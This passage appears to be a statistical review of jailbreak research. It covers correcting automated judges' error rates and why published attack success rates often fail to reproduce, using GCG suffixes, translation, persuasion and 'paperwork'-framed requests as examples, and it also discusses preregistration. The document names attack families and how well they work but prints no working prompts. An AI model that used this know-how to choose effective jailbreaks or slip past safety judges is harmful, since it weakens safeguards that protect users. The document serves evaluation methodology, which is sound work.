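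Some papers miscalculate their judges' error rates. *SARSteer* reports a false negative rate of 3/500, and *Safe in the Future* reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%. All three figures divide the errors by the whole sample instead of by the number of real successes or failures. This affects a conclusion in *Safe in the Future*, which treats its success rates as lower bounds because its judge missed more violations than it wrongly flagged. When calculated correctly, both error rates are near 13%, so the bias changes direction at a true success rate of about 50%, and the judge would overstate rates below that.

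The error rates may also need weighting, because Timm and colleagues selected 400 of their 600 responses to balance the judge's two verdicts. If the judge labeled most responses in the full data as failures and the published rates are unweighted, the evaluators missed more than 24% of successes and had a false positive rate below 2%.

High agreement is compatible with the low precision in the Coin Flip study, because precision falls when real positives are rare, as it does for detectors. Of the responses that the *SARSteer* judge marked unsafe, 81% were unsafe, but so were 37% of all responses in that sample. If only 4% of all responses had been unsafe, the same true and false positive rates would give a precision of about 23%, close to StrongREJECT's 21.6%. Real positives are rare in attacks that make thousands of attempts, because the attempts mostly fail.

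Attacks may also make responses harder to judge. All 43 false positives in *SARSteer* began with a clear refusal and then discussed the subject harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. An attack that produced more such responses would raise the false positive rate. The Coin Flip data can't separate this effect from the rarity of real successes, because they don't include the responses that StrongREJECT rejected.

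### Multiplying by precision

The researchers behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected success rates with a simple formula:

corrected rate = ASR × precision

Removing the false successes does not add back the real ones that the judge missed, so the result estimates TPR × *a*, which is lower than the true success rate *a* unless the judge catches every real success. The shortfall is the share of responses marked as failures multiplied by the fraction of those that are really successes.

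Precision also depends on the true success rate, so a value measured on one attack doesn't apply to another with a different rate. The formula is also designed for one verdict per prompt. If a prompt has ten responses marked as successes, each with an independent 22% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or 92%, so multiplying by 0.22 would greatly understate the success rate on such prompts. The same researchers recommend collecting several positive verdicts per request instead of stopping at the first, which helps if the judge doesn't make the same mistake each time.

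### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Rogan and Gladen published their correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the formula for the expected ASR for *a*:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With an observed ASR of 40%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, the corrected rate is (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 29%. If the observed ASR were 15%, the corrected rate would be −7%. An impossible value like this can arise by chance when the true rate is near zero, but it may also mean that the FPR is wrong for these responses.

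Researchers estimate the TPR and FPR from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. The uncertainty in these estimates adds to the uncertainty in the ASR. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

( ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ) / (TPR − FPR)²

Here *n* is the number of responses labeled only by the judge, and the calibration set contains *m*₀ real failures and *m*₁ real successes. Adding more automated verdicts shrinks only the first term. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for samples with few labels. In their simulations with 1,000 judged responses and 200 calibration labels, the 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. For most true rates, an interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value.

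They also show how to divide the labelling between failures and successes. For a fairly accurate judge, the best ratio is roughly

m₀ / m₁ = (1/ASR − 1) × √( FPR / (1 − TPR) )

In the example, this gives about two failures for every success. The researcher can't pick responses by the judge's verdict to reach this ratio, because that would distort the estimated TPR and FPR.

### Prediction-powered inference

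Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's rate and subtracts the average error that the judge made on a random sample labelled by people:

estimate = judge's rate on the unlabelled responses − (judge's rate on the labelled sample − human rate on the labelled sample)

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adjusts it by a chosen fraction λ of the difference between the judge's two rates:

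estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled responses − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 means the judge is ignored. PPI++ chooses the value that minimises the variance, so a poor judge has little influence.

Suppose a judge marks 400 of 1,000 responses as successes. People label another 200 responses, drawn at random from the same run, and find 60 successes. The judge marked 54 of those 60 and 28 of the 140 failures, so its TPR is 90%, its FPR is 20% and its precision is 54/82, or 66%. The methods give these results:

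| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 40% | ±3.0 points |
| Uncorrected rate × precision | 26% | – |
| Rogan–Gladen | 29% | ±8.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 29% | ±6.3 points |
| PPI++ | 29% | ±5.1 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 30% | ±6.4 points |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest margin and is the furthest from the others. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a wider margin than the human labels alone, so a researcher using it would have done better to ignore the judge.

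Lee and colleagues calculated that, for a judge equally accurate on successes and failures, the Rogan–Gladen estimator can be more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone only if that accuracy is above about 85%, even with unlimited automated verdicts. At 90% accuracy, it is more precise only when the true success rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough, although a judge on an easier benchmark was.

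In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. The variance of PPI++ is lower still, and for yes-or-no verdicts no standard method has a lower one. These results assume that the labelled responses are a random sample of those under study.

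### When the labels come from somewhere else

Researchers often have human labels from an earlier study. Suppose the earlier set contains 100 successes and 100 failures, and the judge has the same TPR and FPR as before. It marks 90 of the successes and 20 of the failures as successes, so its success rate is 55%, while the human rate is 50%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract only this five-point difference from the new study's 40% and give 35%, when the true rate is 29%. Multiplying the 40% by the judge's precision in the earlier set (90/110, or 82%) would give 33%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would still be 29%, because it takes only the TPR and FPR from the earlier set.

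Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because of this robustness. In their simulations, they kept the true rate in the test data at 50% and varied it in the calibration data from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two rates differed, but Rogan–Gladen was not. However, the simulations held the judge's TPR and FPR constant, and both can change with the attack or model. For a new attack, it is therefore safer to label a fresh random sample and use PPI++. Reusing old labels with Rogan–Gladen saves labeling work but requires evidence that the error rates still apply.

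### A judge whose TPR barely exceeds its FPR

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, so when J is small, small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the corrected rate. If a judge has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, an observed ASR of 45% gives a corrected rate of 25%. If the FPR is really 42%, the corrected rate is 17%. For the judge in the main example, whose J is 0.70, the same two-point change would lower the estimate only from 29% to 26%. When J is zero, the judge is equally likely to label a success or a failure as a success, so its verdicts contain no information about the true success rate.

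In simulations with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, Chen and colleagues found that Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times wider than PPI++ intervals. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using a random 10% of the votes, fewer than 50 in each comparison, for calibration. The two automated judges had J values from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen had average widths of 76 to 96 percentage points. Those from PPI++ averaged 27 to 30 points and contained the true rate about as often as they should.

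### One calibration set for several models

Calibrating a judge on one model's responses and applying the correction to another model saves labels, but it can widen a false gap between the two. In the example of systems A and B, a researcher might estimate TPR and FPR from A's responses and use them for both. The corrected rate for A would be right, at 50%, but the rate for B would be (0.60 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 73%. The false gap would grow from 14 points to 23.

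Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case of this in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known correct answers, and a language model judged whether each answer was right. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the methods gave these estimates of its lead:

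| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared calibration set | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration sets | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration sets | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave an estimate further from the true value than no correction did, and its interval clearly excluded that value. Separate Rogan–Gladen calibration avoided this false certainty, but its interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval also excluded the true value.

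Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong reason not to use a shared calibration set, but an interval that includes zero is not enough to justify using one. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and the models' true accuracies were almost equal. The shared correction still gave Qwen a statistically significant lead of six to nine points, depending on the judge.

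These experiments used knowledge questions, not attacks, so the size of the error may differ in safety research. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) is more optimistic about reusing a judge's error estimates. In its tests of attacks on three models, the uncertainty due to the judge depended mainly on the type of attack, and the intervals for a given attack were equally wide on each model. The researchers suggest attaching these intervals to future tests that use the same judge. But two models can have equally wide intervals even if the judge overstates one model's rate and understates the other's. In the Coin Flip results, the same judge's accuracy on plain requests differed by 13 points between Llama and Gemma, which is also evidence against assuming that only the attack matters.

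### Agreement among judges

Using several judges reduces errors only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each have an FPR of 20%. If their errors are independent, a majority vote has an FPR of about 10%. If all three misread the same harmless responses, the FPR stays at 20%. With independent errors, requiring all three to flag a response would cut the FPR to 0.8%, but if each judge has a TPR of 90%, the group's TPR would be only 73%.

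Automated judges with similar training or instructions can easily share a bias, and as with human labellers, agreement between them can't reveal it. In *Into the Gray Zone* (2026), several language models agreed strongly about which attacks had succeeded, but all of them reported higher success rates than people did.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured agreement with a concordance score. If *p* is the share of judges that mark a response as harmful, the score is

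concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For four judges, the agreement score is 1 if they are unanimous, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. On several of the 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous on average but consistently contradicted the human labels. The labelled responses had all passed StrongREJECT, so the study can't show how common such cases are among ordinary responses.

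The researchers then looked at responses that every judge but one had misclassified. The remaining judge usually got them wrong too. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% on the balanced data to 17% on these responses. Much of this drop could come from a general tendency to answer "harmful" rather than from particular responses that fool every judge. Suppose each judge marks 80% of harmful and 70% of harmless responses as harmful, and their errors are otherwise independent. Nearly all the responses that three judges get wrong would then be harmless, and the fourth judge's accuracy would fall from 55% on balanced data to 31% on those responses.

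The researchers also propose a benchmark of 41 requests on which judges were most accurate. Average accuracy was 70% on these, compared with 53% or 57% on all 100 (the paper gives both figures). Part of the improvement is probably luck, because they chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. A benchmark of easily judged requests also estimates a different success rate, and it may leave out subtle harms such as propaganda. For those harms, having people label a random sample is a more direct remedy than removing the requests.

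## Do published red-team findings reproduce?

A second team that reruns a published attack may get a different success rate even if the attack works as described. Papers leave out many details of how the researchers ran the model, and some of those details can change the result more than the choice of attack does.

### One attack, six set-ups

Beyer and colleagues measured this effect for the suffix-search attack GCG. They ran it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, with the first 100 prompts of *HarmBench*. A prompt counted as a success if any suffix tried during the search worked. Between runs they varied the following details:

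- the chat template, a fixed layout of markers that separates the system prompt (general instructions to the model), the user's message and the reply
- quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and slightly alters its calculations
- the filter that discards suffixes no user could type into a chat

| Chat template | Suffix filter | Number format | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
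| Hugging Face default | strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's recommendation | standard | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's recommendation | strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta's recommendation | allows unusual characters | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's recommendation | strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system prompt | strict | 16-bit | 47% |

Any of these set-ups could appear in a paper as "GCG on Llama-3.1-8B". With 100 prompts, differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the 30-point gap between 77% and 47% is far too large for that. The paper reports a 14% lower ASR for the 8-bit model, but that figure compares 71% with 85%, from two runs that also used different templates. With Meta's template in both runs, the gap is six points.

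A programming error can have a similar effect. Llama 2 begins every reply with an invisible space. When the attack code ignored that space, GCG succeeded on 63% of prompts after 250 steps, compared with 91% when the code accounted for it. The error is hard to notice because the program still runs and the space disappears when the output becomes readable text.

This error made the attack look weaker. Researchers who test a new defence against a faulty copy of an old attack will overstate how well the defence works, and those who compare a new attack with the faulty copy will overstate the new attack's lead. Other errors raise an attack's measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used attack programs often fail to discard suffixes that no user could send, so some recorded successes may be impossible in practice.

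### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

The largest reproduction of this kind, *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 attacks published from 2023 to 2025, some of them variants from the same paper. Language models rebuilt each attack, taking 28 minutes on average. One model turned the paper into a plan, another wrote the program, and a third compared the program with the plan line by line. The researchers then tested each attack on the dataset and target model from its paper, using the same judge where they could.

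These are the gaps between the reproduced and published success rates, calculated from the two rates in the paper's main table (three of the gaps printed there don't match those rates):

| Size of gap | Attacks | Reproduced rate higher | Reproduced rate lower | Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 points | 18 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 to 10 points | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| More than 10 points | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

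The gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points, with an average size of about six points. Fang and colleagues present the signed average, +0.26 points, as high fidelity, but positive and negative gaps cancel in that average. The average size is a better guide to how far a single published rate may be off.

The 15 attacks with published rates of at least 90% came out 3.2 points lower on average, and the other 15 came out 3.7 points higher, so the differences nearly cancel out in the overall average. Some of this is expected, because a rate near 100% has little room to rise and the highest published rates are the most likely to have been inflated by chance.

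A reproduced rate far above the published one is also a failure to reproduce. The attack with the +20 gap had a published rate of 68% and a reproduced rate of 88%. Fang and colleagues explain that their version retried failed requests more persistently and kept its focus on the main disguised word. This made it a somewhat different attack, so its result doesn't confirm the published rate.

Even a perfect match between the published and reproduced success rates supports only part of the original claim. The researchers kept each paper's own definition of success, so a lenient judge would inflate both rates equally. For three attacks whose papers relied on human judges, the researchers used GPT-4o instead and therefore did not test the human judgments.

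### What the original code added

The rebuilding system had access to the original researchers' code for 22 of the 30 attacks. On average, those attacks scored 2.0 points above their published rates, while the eight rebuilt from the paper alone scored 4.5 points below.

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of the code directly by rebuilding five attacks with and without it. The average success rate was 66.5% from the papers alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with a published average of 77.0%. The code raised the success rate by about five percentage points for an attack that consists mainly of a template, and by 49 for one that depends on a long, multi-part procedure. According to the researchers, the code mostly supplied small details that the papers had left out, such as default settings and the required format of a reply.

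The 20-point average probably overstates the usual benefit of having the code, because the five attacks included those that most exceeded their published rates in the main experiment, where the system had used the code. Still, someone who works from a paper without its code and gets a much lower rate has only weak evidence that the paper was wrong.

### Refining until the numbers match

When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of its published rate, the system made one further attempt. A different language model looked for discrepancies, changed the program and reran the test. This happened for six attacks. Their average shortfall shrank from 16.2 to 7.6 points, and five of the six improved. (The final rates in the main table imply a shortfall of 5.7 points for the six attacks marked as refined.)

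This step is reasonable because Fang and colleagues found that small errors in prompt structure or retry rules can greatly reduce an attack's success, and a result this low is a good reason to look for a bug. For the attack that did not improve, the main logic already matched the original code, according to the refinement notes. The researchers suspect differences in message formatting and output limits.

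However, the system used the published success rates to decide which programs to review. If a paper had overstated its rate, the system would have treated the lower, correct result as a fault in the rebuild. It did not review attacks that exceeded their published rates by 14 or 20 points. It also kept a revised program only if it scored at least as high as the first version.

Luck alone can make a second attempt look like an improvement. Suppose a rebuilt attack has a true success rate of 80%, as published, and the researchers test it on 50 prompts. It has a 3% chance of succeeding on 34 or fewer, which is at least 12 points short and triggers the extra attempt. A second test of the unchanged program would average 80%, so the gap would disappear without any fix. This would affect only about one attack in 30, so most of the six probably had real faults.

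The refined results are therefore not independent tests of the published rates; they show that someone who knows the target rate can get closer to it. The other 24 results are better evidence because the system did not revise those programs in response to their success rates. If the six original shortfalls are restored, the overall average changes from +0.3 to about −1.8 points, and the number of shortfalls above ten points rises from two to six. The results still broadly agree with the published rates, but those from before refinement more realistically show what a second team would get at its first attempt.

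### A translation attack that reproduced only in part

A replication can produce a similar response without supporting the original claim about it. In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. Their paper showed the opening of one response, which appeared to give dangerous instructions. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* presents three complete responses that GPT-4 gave when sent the same request again. All three began much like the original, but none contained useful information.

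Their test shows that the example did not support the claim, and that the missing part of a shortened response can determine whether the attack succeeded. They report similar impressions of several other attacks. They did not remeasure the 43% rate, so their test doesn't show what the correct figure would have been.

They then tested 37 attacks on three models from 2023 and 2024, and most scored far lower than in the papers that introduced them. Some of the difference comes from stricter scoring. Their score measures how specific and convincing an answer is, while many earlier papers counted any response that was not a refusal as a success. But they also found that attacks can make a model's answers worse. When they applied the attacks to a model without safety training, which would answer the requests anyway, the attacks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to produce poorer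 answers. The same attacks also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 harmless exam questions.

### The October 2026 study

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap for translation attacks. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, small open models from 2023 and 2025, with 50 AdvBench requests chosen to avoid near-duplicates. They used the same three automated judges as for their repeated plain requests: the refusal-phrase rule, the classifier, and Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's grading instructions. The table shows average success rates across the three target models:

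| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranked first with two of the judges and last with the third. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna responses that a scoring model had picked out and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. No judge was consistently the strictest, since the fictional scenario scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with Qwen3. Without human labels for each response, the researchers can't determine which judge was right about the other attacks.

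The persuasion attack's top rank calls for particular caution because the Qwen3 model that judged the responses also wrote the attack's prompts. It may have scored responses to its own wording too highly. But the same model also helped to run another attack and gave it a success rate of only 21%, so using one model for both attacking and judging doesn't guarantee a high score.

The study shows that a second team could run the same attack on the same requests and reach the opposite conclusion about how that attack ranks because the team used a different judge. Its results are not evidence that the original papers' success rates were wrong, because the study was not an attempt to reproduce them and several of its attacks used smaller models or different settings.

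Nguyen and colleagues also list what a study should record so that others can check its numbers and repeat the test:

| Part of the study | What to record |
|---|---|
| Success | definition, score threshold, and whether the rate counts responses or requests |
| Requests | exact text, source version, selection rule, and the policy each request would violate |
| Target model | model version, number format, message format, system prompt, sampling settings and random seeds |
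| Attack | code version, settings, and what the attacker can see or change |
| Attempts | every prompt and response in order, including failed calls, retries and the reason for stopping |
| Baseline | results for the plain requests with the same settings and number of responses |
| Judge | version, instructions, original scores, unreadable outputs, and which responses it evaluated |
| Human labels | who labelled, their instructions, how the responses were chosen, and how disagreements were settled |
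| Uncertainty | results for each request and from repeated runs of the whole experiment |

The target-model row would have exposed most of the differences between the Llama set-ups that Beyer and colleagues tested. But the record is demanding, and the study that proposes it does not meet its requirements. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment, and they acknowledge that they lack documented attempt histories and a formal labelling procedure. An underlying thesis doesn't fully specify which responses each judge received. These gaps illustrate how hard it is to reconstruct such details after the work is done.

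### Different answers at temperature zero

The three GPT-4 responses to the Scots Gaelic request differed even at temperature zero (greedy decoding), which in theory should always produce the same response to the same prompt. One possible cause is rounding, because a computer may add the same numbers in a different order on different runs and get a slightly different result. If two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

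This variation usually has little effect on an average. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), it is negligible for models that researchers run on their own computers, and changes the ASR by at most one to three points for some open models accessed through an online service. Individual results can change even when the average does not. If ten prompts out of 100 switch from success to failure and ten others switch the other way, the ASR stays the same. The variation therefore matters most for claims that rest on one example, as in the Scots Gaelic case, and for prompt-by-prompt comparisons.

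### Models that change after publication

Providers can update a hosted model without changing the name users see. Shen and colleagues tested jailbreaks on several versions of ChatGPT in 2023. On the version released on 6 November, about 71% of the jailbreaks had a success rate below 10%. Anyone who tried to reproduce earlier results with that version would have concluded that most of the prompts didn't work, although they may have worked when first tested.

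The weakness had not disappeared, however. When the researchers changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. Sending the old prompts again showed whether those exact texts still worked, while the reworded versions showed whether the model still had the underlying weakness. (These results describe a model from 2023, not current systems.)

Publishing an attack may itself make the finding harder to reproduce. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that GCG prompts succeeded on 44% to 50% of requests to GPT-3.5, depending on the dataset. After the researchers released the prompts in 2024, the success rate on GPT models fell to about 5%. They attribute the drop to safety patches, which is plausible, but a general update by the provider around the same time could also explain it.

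More recent evidence suggests that not every published attack loses effectiveness on its original target. In a study published more than two years after the attacks, Fang and colleagues rebuilt two attacks from late 2023 and tested them on GPT-4. The first had a success rate of 64%, compared with 62% as published, and the second had 42.0%, compared with 41.6%. The first attack writes new prompts for each target, which may help it keep working after changes that would block a fixed text, but the second uses a fixed template.

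A finding can reproduce well on the model in the paper and still poorly predict results on that model's successor. Three of the rebuilt attacks had success rates of 42%, 86% and 88% on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but all three failed on every request to GPT-5.1, a 2025 model. Another attack succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1, so the newer model was not immune to all old methods. The average success rate over all 30 attacks was 29.5%.

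All 30 reproductions by Fang and colleagues used hosted targets, and nobody will be able to repeat them exactly once the providers withdraw those models. Open models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy. A hosted judge can also change, which would alter the measured ASR even if the target stayed the same. For that reason, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* includes a small judge that others can run on their own computers, along with instructions for using a hosted one.

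An open model can also help separate changes in the target from changes in the set-up. Suppose an attack's ASR on a hosted model falls from 40% to 20% over a year, while its ASR on a saved copy of an open model falls from 40% to 35% in the same two tests. The open model hasn't changed, so its five-point drop must come from the set-up, the judge or chance. If those affected both models equally, about 15 points of the hosted model's 20-point drop come from a change in the target.

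### Would a second human team find the same weaknesses?

Human red teaming is harder to repeat than an automated attack because no code specifies how a person comes up with the next prompt. It is unclear whether anyone has published a comparison of two teams independently red-teaming the same language model, but one can estimate the likely result with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses, and two equally skilled teams each have a 30% chance of independently finding each one. Each team will find about 30, but only about nine will appear on both lists, even though every finding on either list is real. The second team could test whether the first team's findings are real by running the same prompts. Searching from scratch instead measures how thorough one search is.

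The overlap can also be used to estimate how many weaknesses exist in total, with a method that ecologists use to count animals:

estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

In the example, this gives 30 × 30 / 9 = 100, the correct number. The method assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find, which is unlikely. If 20 weaknesses are easy, with a 90% chance of discovery, and 80 are hard, with a 15% chance, each team will still find 30. They will now share 18, mostly the easy ones, and the estimate will be 50, half the true number. High agreement between teams can mean that both found mainly the obvious weaknesses. The teams also need a common rule for when two prompts reveal the same weakness, since a broad rule would increase the overlap.

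Differences in skill would lower the overlap between the findings of two red-team events. Organisers of contests like that of Dziemian and colleagues could measure this overlap without a second event by randomly splitting the entrants in half and comparing what each half found.

### Should researchers publish their prompts?

The best evidence for open release comes from five attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt with and without the code. The average success rate was about 20 points lower without it. Releasing prompts and complete responses also lets readers find problems that a success rate doesn't show, such as when Vicuna returned translations instead of answers.

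The same materials can help attackers. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that automatic rebuilding makes known attacks easier to run at scale. They call for responsible release, but their statement doesn't specify what that requires. The risk depends on what researchers publish. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* notes that a working jailbreak can be applied to any question, while a harmful response answers only one. The paper limits its dataset to requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the responses would add little danger. That argument dates from 2024 and covers only the paper's own requests, so it would not justify publishing responses that contain expertise a web search can't provide.

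Developers can also train their models on released prompts. This is useful if it makes the models safer, but it makes the prompts a weaker test. Beyer and colleagues describe a model that its developers had trained to resist GCG. It also resisted other attacks that aim for the same opening words in the response, but it remained vulnerable to one that works differently. A researcher who tested such a model only on familiar attacks would overestimate its safety. The drop to 5% after the release of the GCG prompts may also reflect a defence against those particular prompts. Testing newly generated suffixes would help to show whether it does.

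Researchers can publish some of their materials and restrict access to the rest. The requests, settings, judge's instructions and individual verdicts usually carry little risk, and they let others recalculate the success rate and repeat much of the analysis. Prompts that still work against a hosted model are more dangerous, so it makes sense to report them to the provider first and share them only with researchers who need to rerun the attack. This delays independent checks, and the provider may change the model before anyone can run them. Sharing saved responses with a few outside reviewers would at least let them check whether the original successes were real.

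## How should a study of prompt data be designed so that its findings hold?

An invented study illustrates how to combine the safeguards. Over ten weeks, a company's detector flagged 20,000 prompts, about 30% of them attacks. While reading early prompts from the company's chat app, an analyst notices attacks that present a harmful request as an item on an office form. She suspects that this "paperwork" family succeeds unusually often. Her claim can cover only attacks that the detector flags, because the log contains no others.

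### Separate data for finding and testing

Before reading further, she divides the log by source and date:

| Part | Source | Prompts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | chat app, weeks 1–6 | 10,000 | to look for patterns |
| Confirmation | chat app, weeks 7–10 | 6,000 | to test whether the pattern lasts |
| Confirmation | email assistant, all weeks | 4,000 | to test whether it appears elsewhere |

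A researcher can analyse the discovery data in any way she likes, but a colleague withholds the confirmation data until she has settled her analysis plan. She also removes confirmation prompts that are near-copies of discovery prompts, since they would only retest the same texts.

She sorts the 3,000 discovery attacks into 12 clusters by their text, checks that the clusters are stable, and sends the model 50 attacks from each. Of these 600 attacks, 120 (20%) succeed. The paperwork cluster has the highest success rate, with 18 of 50 (36%).

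The same separation matters when researchers choose test items by how a model responds to them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested whether refusing a large request makes a model more willing to answer a smaller one. Jordan kept only small requests that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries, then measured the baseline again in the main experiment. If Opus 5's true answer rate for a request were 80%, the rate in the four screening tries would average only 66% when the request passed the screen. Using those tries as the baseline would add 14 points to the apparent effect of any later condition.

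### Why the largest effect shrinks

Like the best of several attack templates, the best of 12 clusters probably owes part of its lead to luck. If all 12 had a true rate of 20%, the highest measured rate would still average about 30%, and new data would bring it back to 20%. If the clusters really differ, some of the lead should remain:

expected true rate = average + (measured rate − average) × V_true / (V_true + V_chance)

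V_true is the variance of the true rates between clusters, and V_chance is the variance due to testing only 50 attacks. Suppose we estimate from earlier tests that the true rates have a standard deviation of 7 points. Chance adds a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 5.7 points. The fraction is then 49 / (49 + 32) = 0.60, and the expected true rate is 20 + 16 × 0.60, or about 30%.

The analyst therefore plans for a lead of 10 points, not 16. For 80% power, she now needs 290 attacks per group instead of 120. With 120, she would miss a real 10-point lead more than half the time.

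*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% reported significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The effects in the replications were about half as large as in the originals.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasion techniques raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3% to 72.0%. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), a more rigorous version by the same team, tested three newer models in 126,000 conversations. According to Jordan, the team preregistered this study, and compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The effect fell from 39 points to 16, but the newer models may resist persuasion better, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from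 the more rigorous design.

### A plan fixed in advance

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan in a registry before collecting or opening the data that will test it. The analyst's plan has five parts:

- **Claim:** on the current model, paperwork attacks have a higher one-shot success rate than other attacks.
- **Sample:** 300 paperwork attacks, each from a different template, and 300 other attacks chosen at random in the same proportions from the two sources.
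- **Membership:** two people apply a written definition of the family.
- **Outcome:** two other people decide whether each response contains material that the company forbids.
- **Decision:** the 95% interval for the difference in success rates settles the claim.

| 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| entirely above 0 | the claim stands |
| entirely below 10 points | she abandons the claim |
| neither | undecided |

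She chose 10 points as the smallest lead that would justify a dedicated safeguard. The interval will be about 13 points wide, so it can't meet both conditions. If 66 paperwork attacks and 60 others succeeded, the interval would run from −4.5 to 8.5 points, and she would abandon the claim.

Under Vaccaro's template for such plans, researchers also specify the exact model version, the full prompts, the judge's instructions and a rule for unreadable responses. They must disclose their pilot tests too, because someone who tried 15 prompts may have registered the one that happened to work. In a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it, Vaccaro ran 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis. Depending on the combination, models appeared to have a strong anchoring bias, none, or the reverse.

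Researchers have begun to preregister studies of attacks. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests attacks on a system that looks up building rules. The researchers recorded their hypotheses in a document before the first attack run and published its digital fingerprint, which would reveal any later edit. They corrected for seven main tests, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.05/7, or 0.0071. One secondary hypothesis required the model to rate its own confidence, but the researchers had not collected those ratings in the registered runs, so they substituted a measure based on the answers' wording. Readers can see this change because the original plan was on record.

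Other model evaluations show how a registered plan can change without losing its value. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose measurements, registered every change before collecting the data it affected and labelled all unregistered analyses as exploratory. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which tests safety instructions in 16 languages, includes a study registered between an exploratory and a confirmatory stage. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), the results did not support the first registered hypothesis. The researchers listed their departures from the original plan, registered a new one, and carried it out on newly simulated respondents with the analysis code frozen.

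Researchers can look at the data before they register a study, and a registry can't rule this out. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose testing the claim on the first suitable model released after registration, which nobody could have tried in advance. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect to find. In one task, the model had to pick which of two days' food logs had fewer calories, and the second day was lower about half the time. A result counted as a false effect if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of cases. Of the 44 false effects in this task that could be followed to a later model, 32 (72.7%) disappeared. In the other task, 73.9% disappeared.

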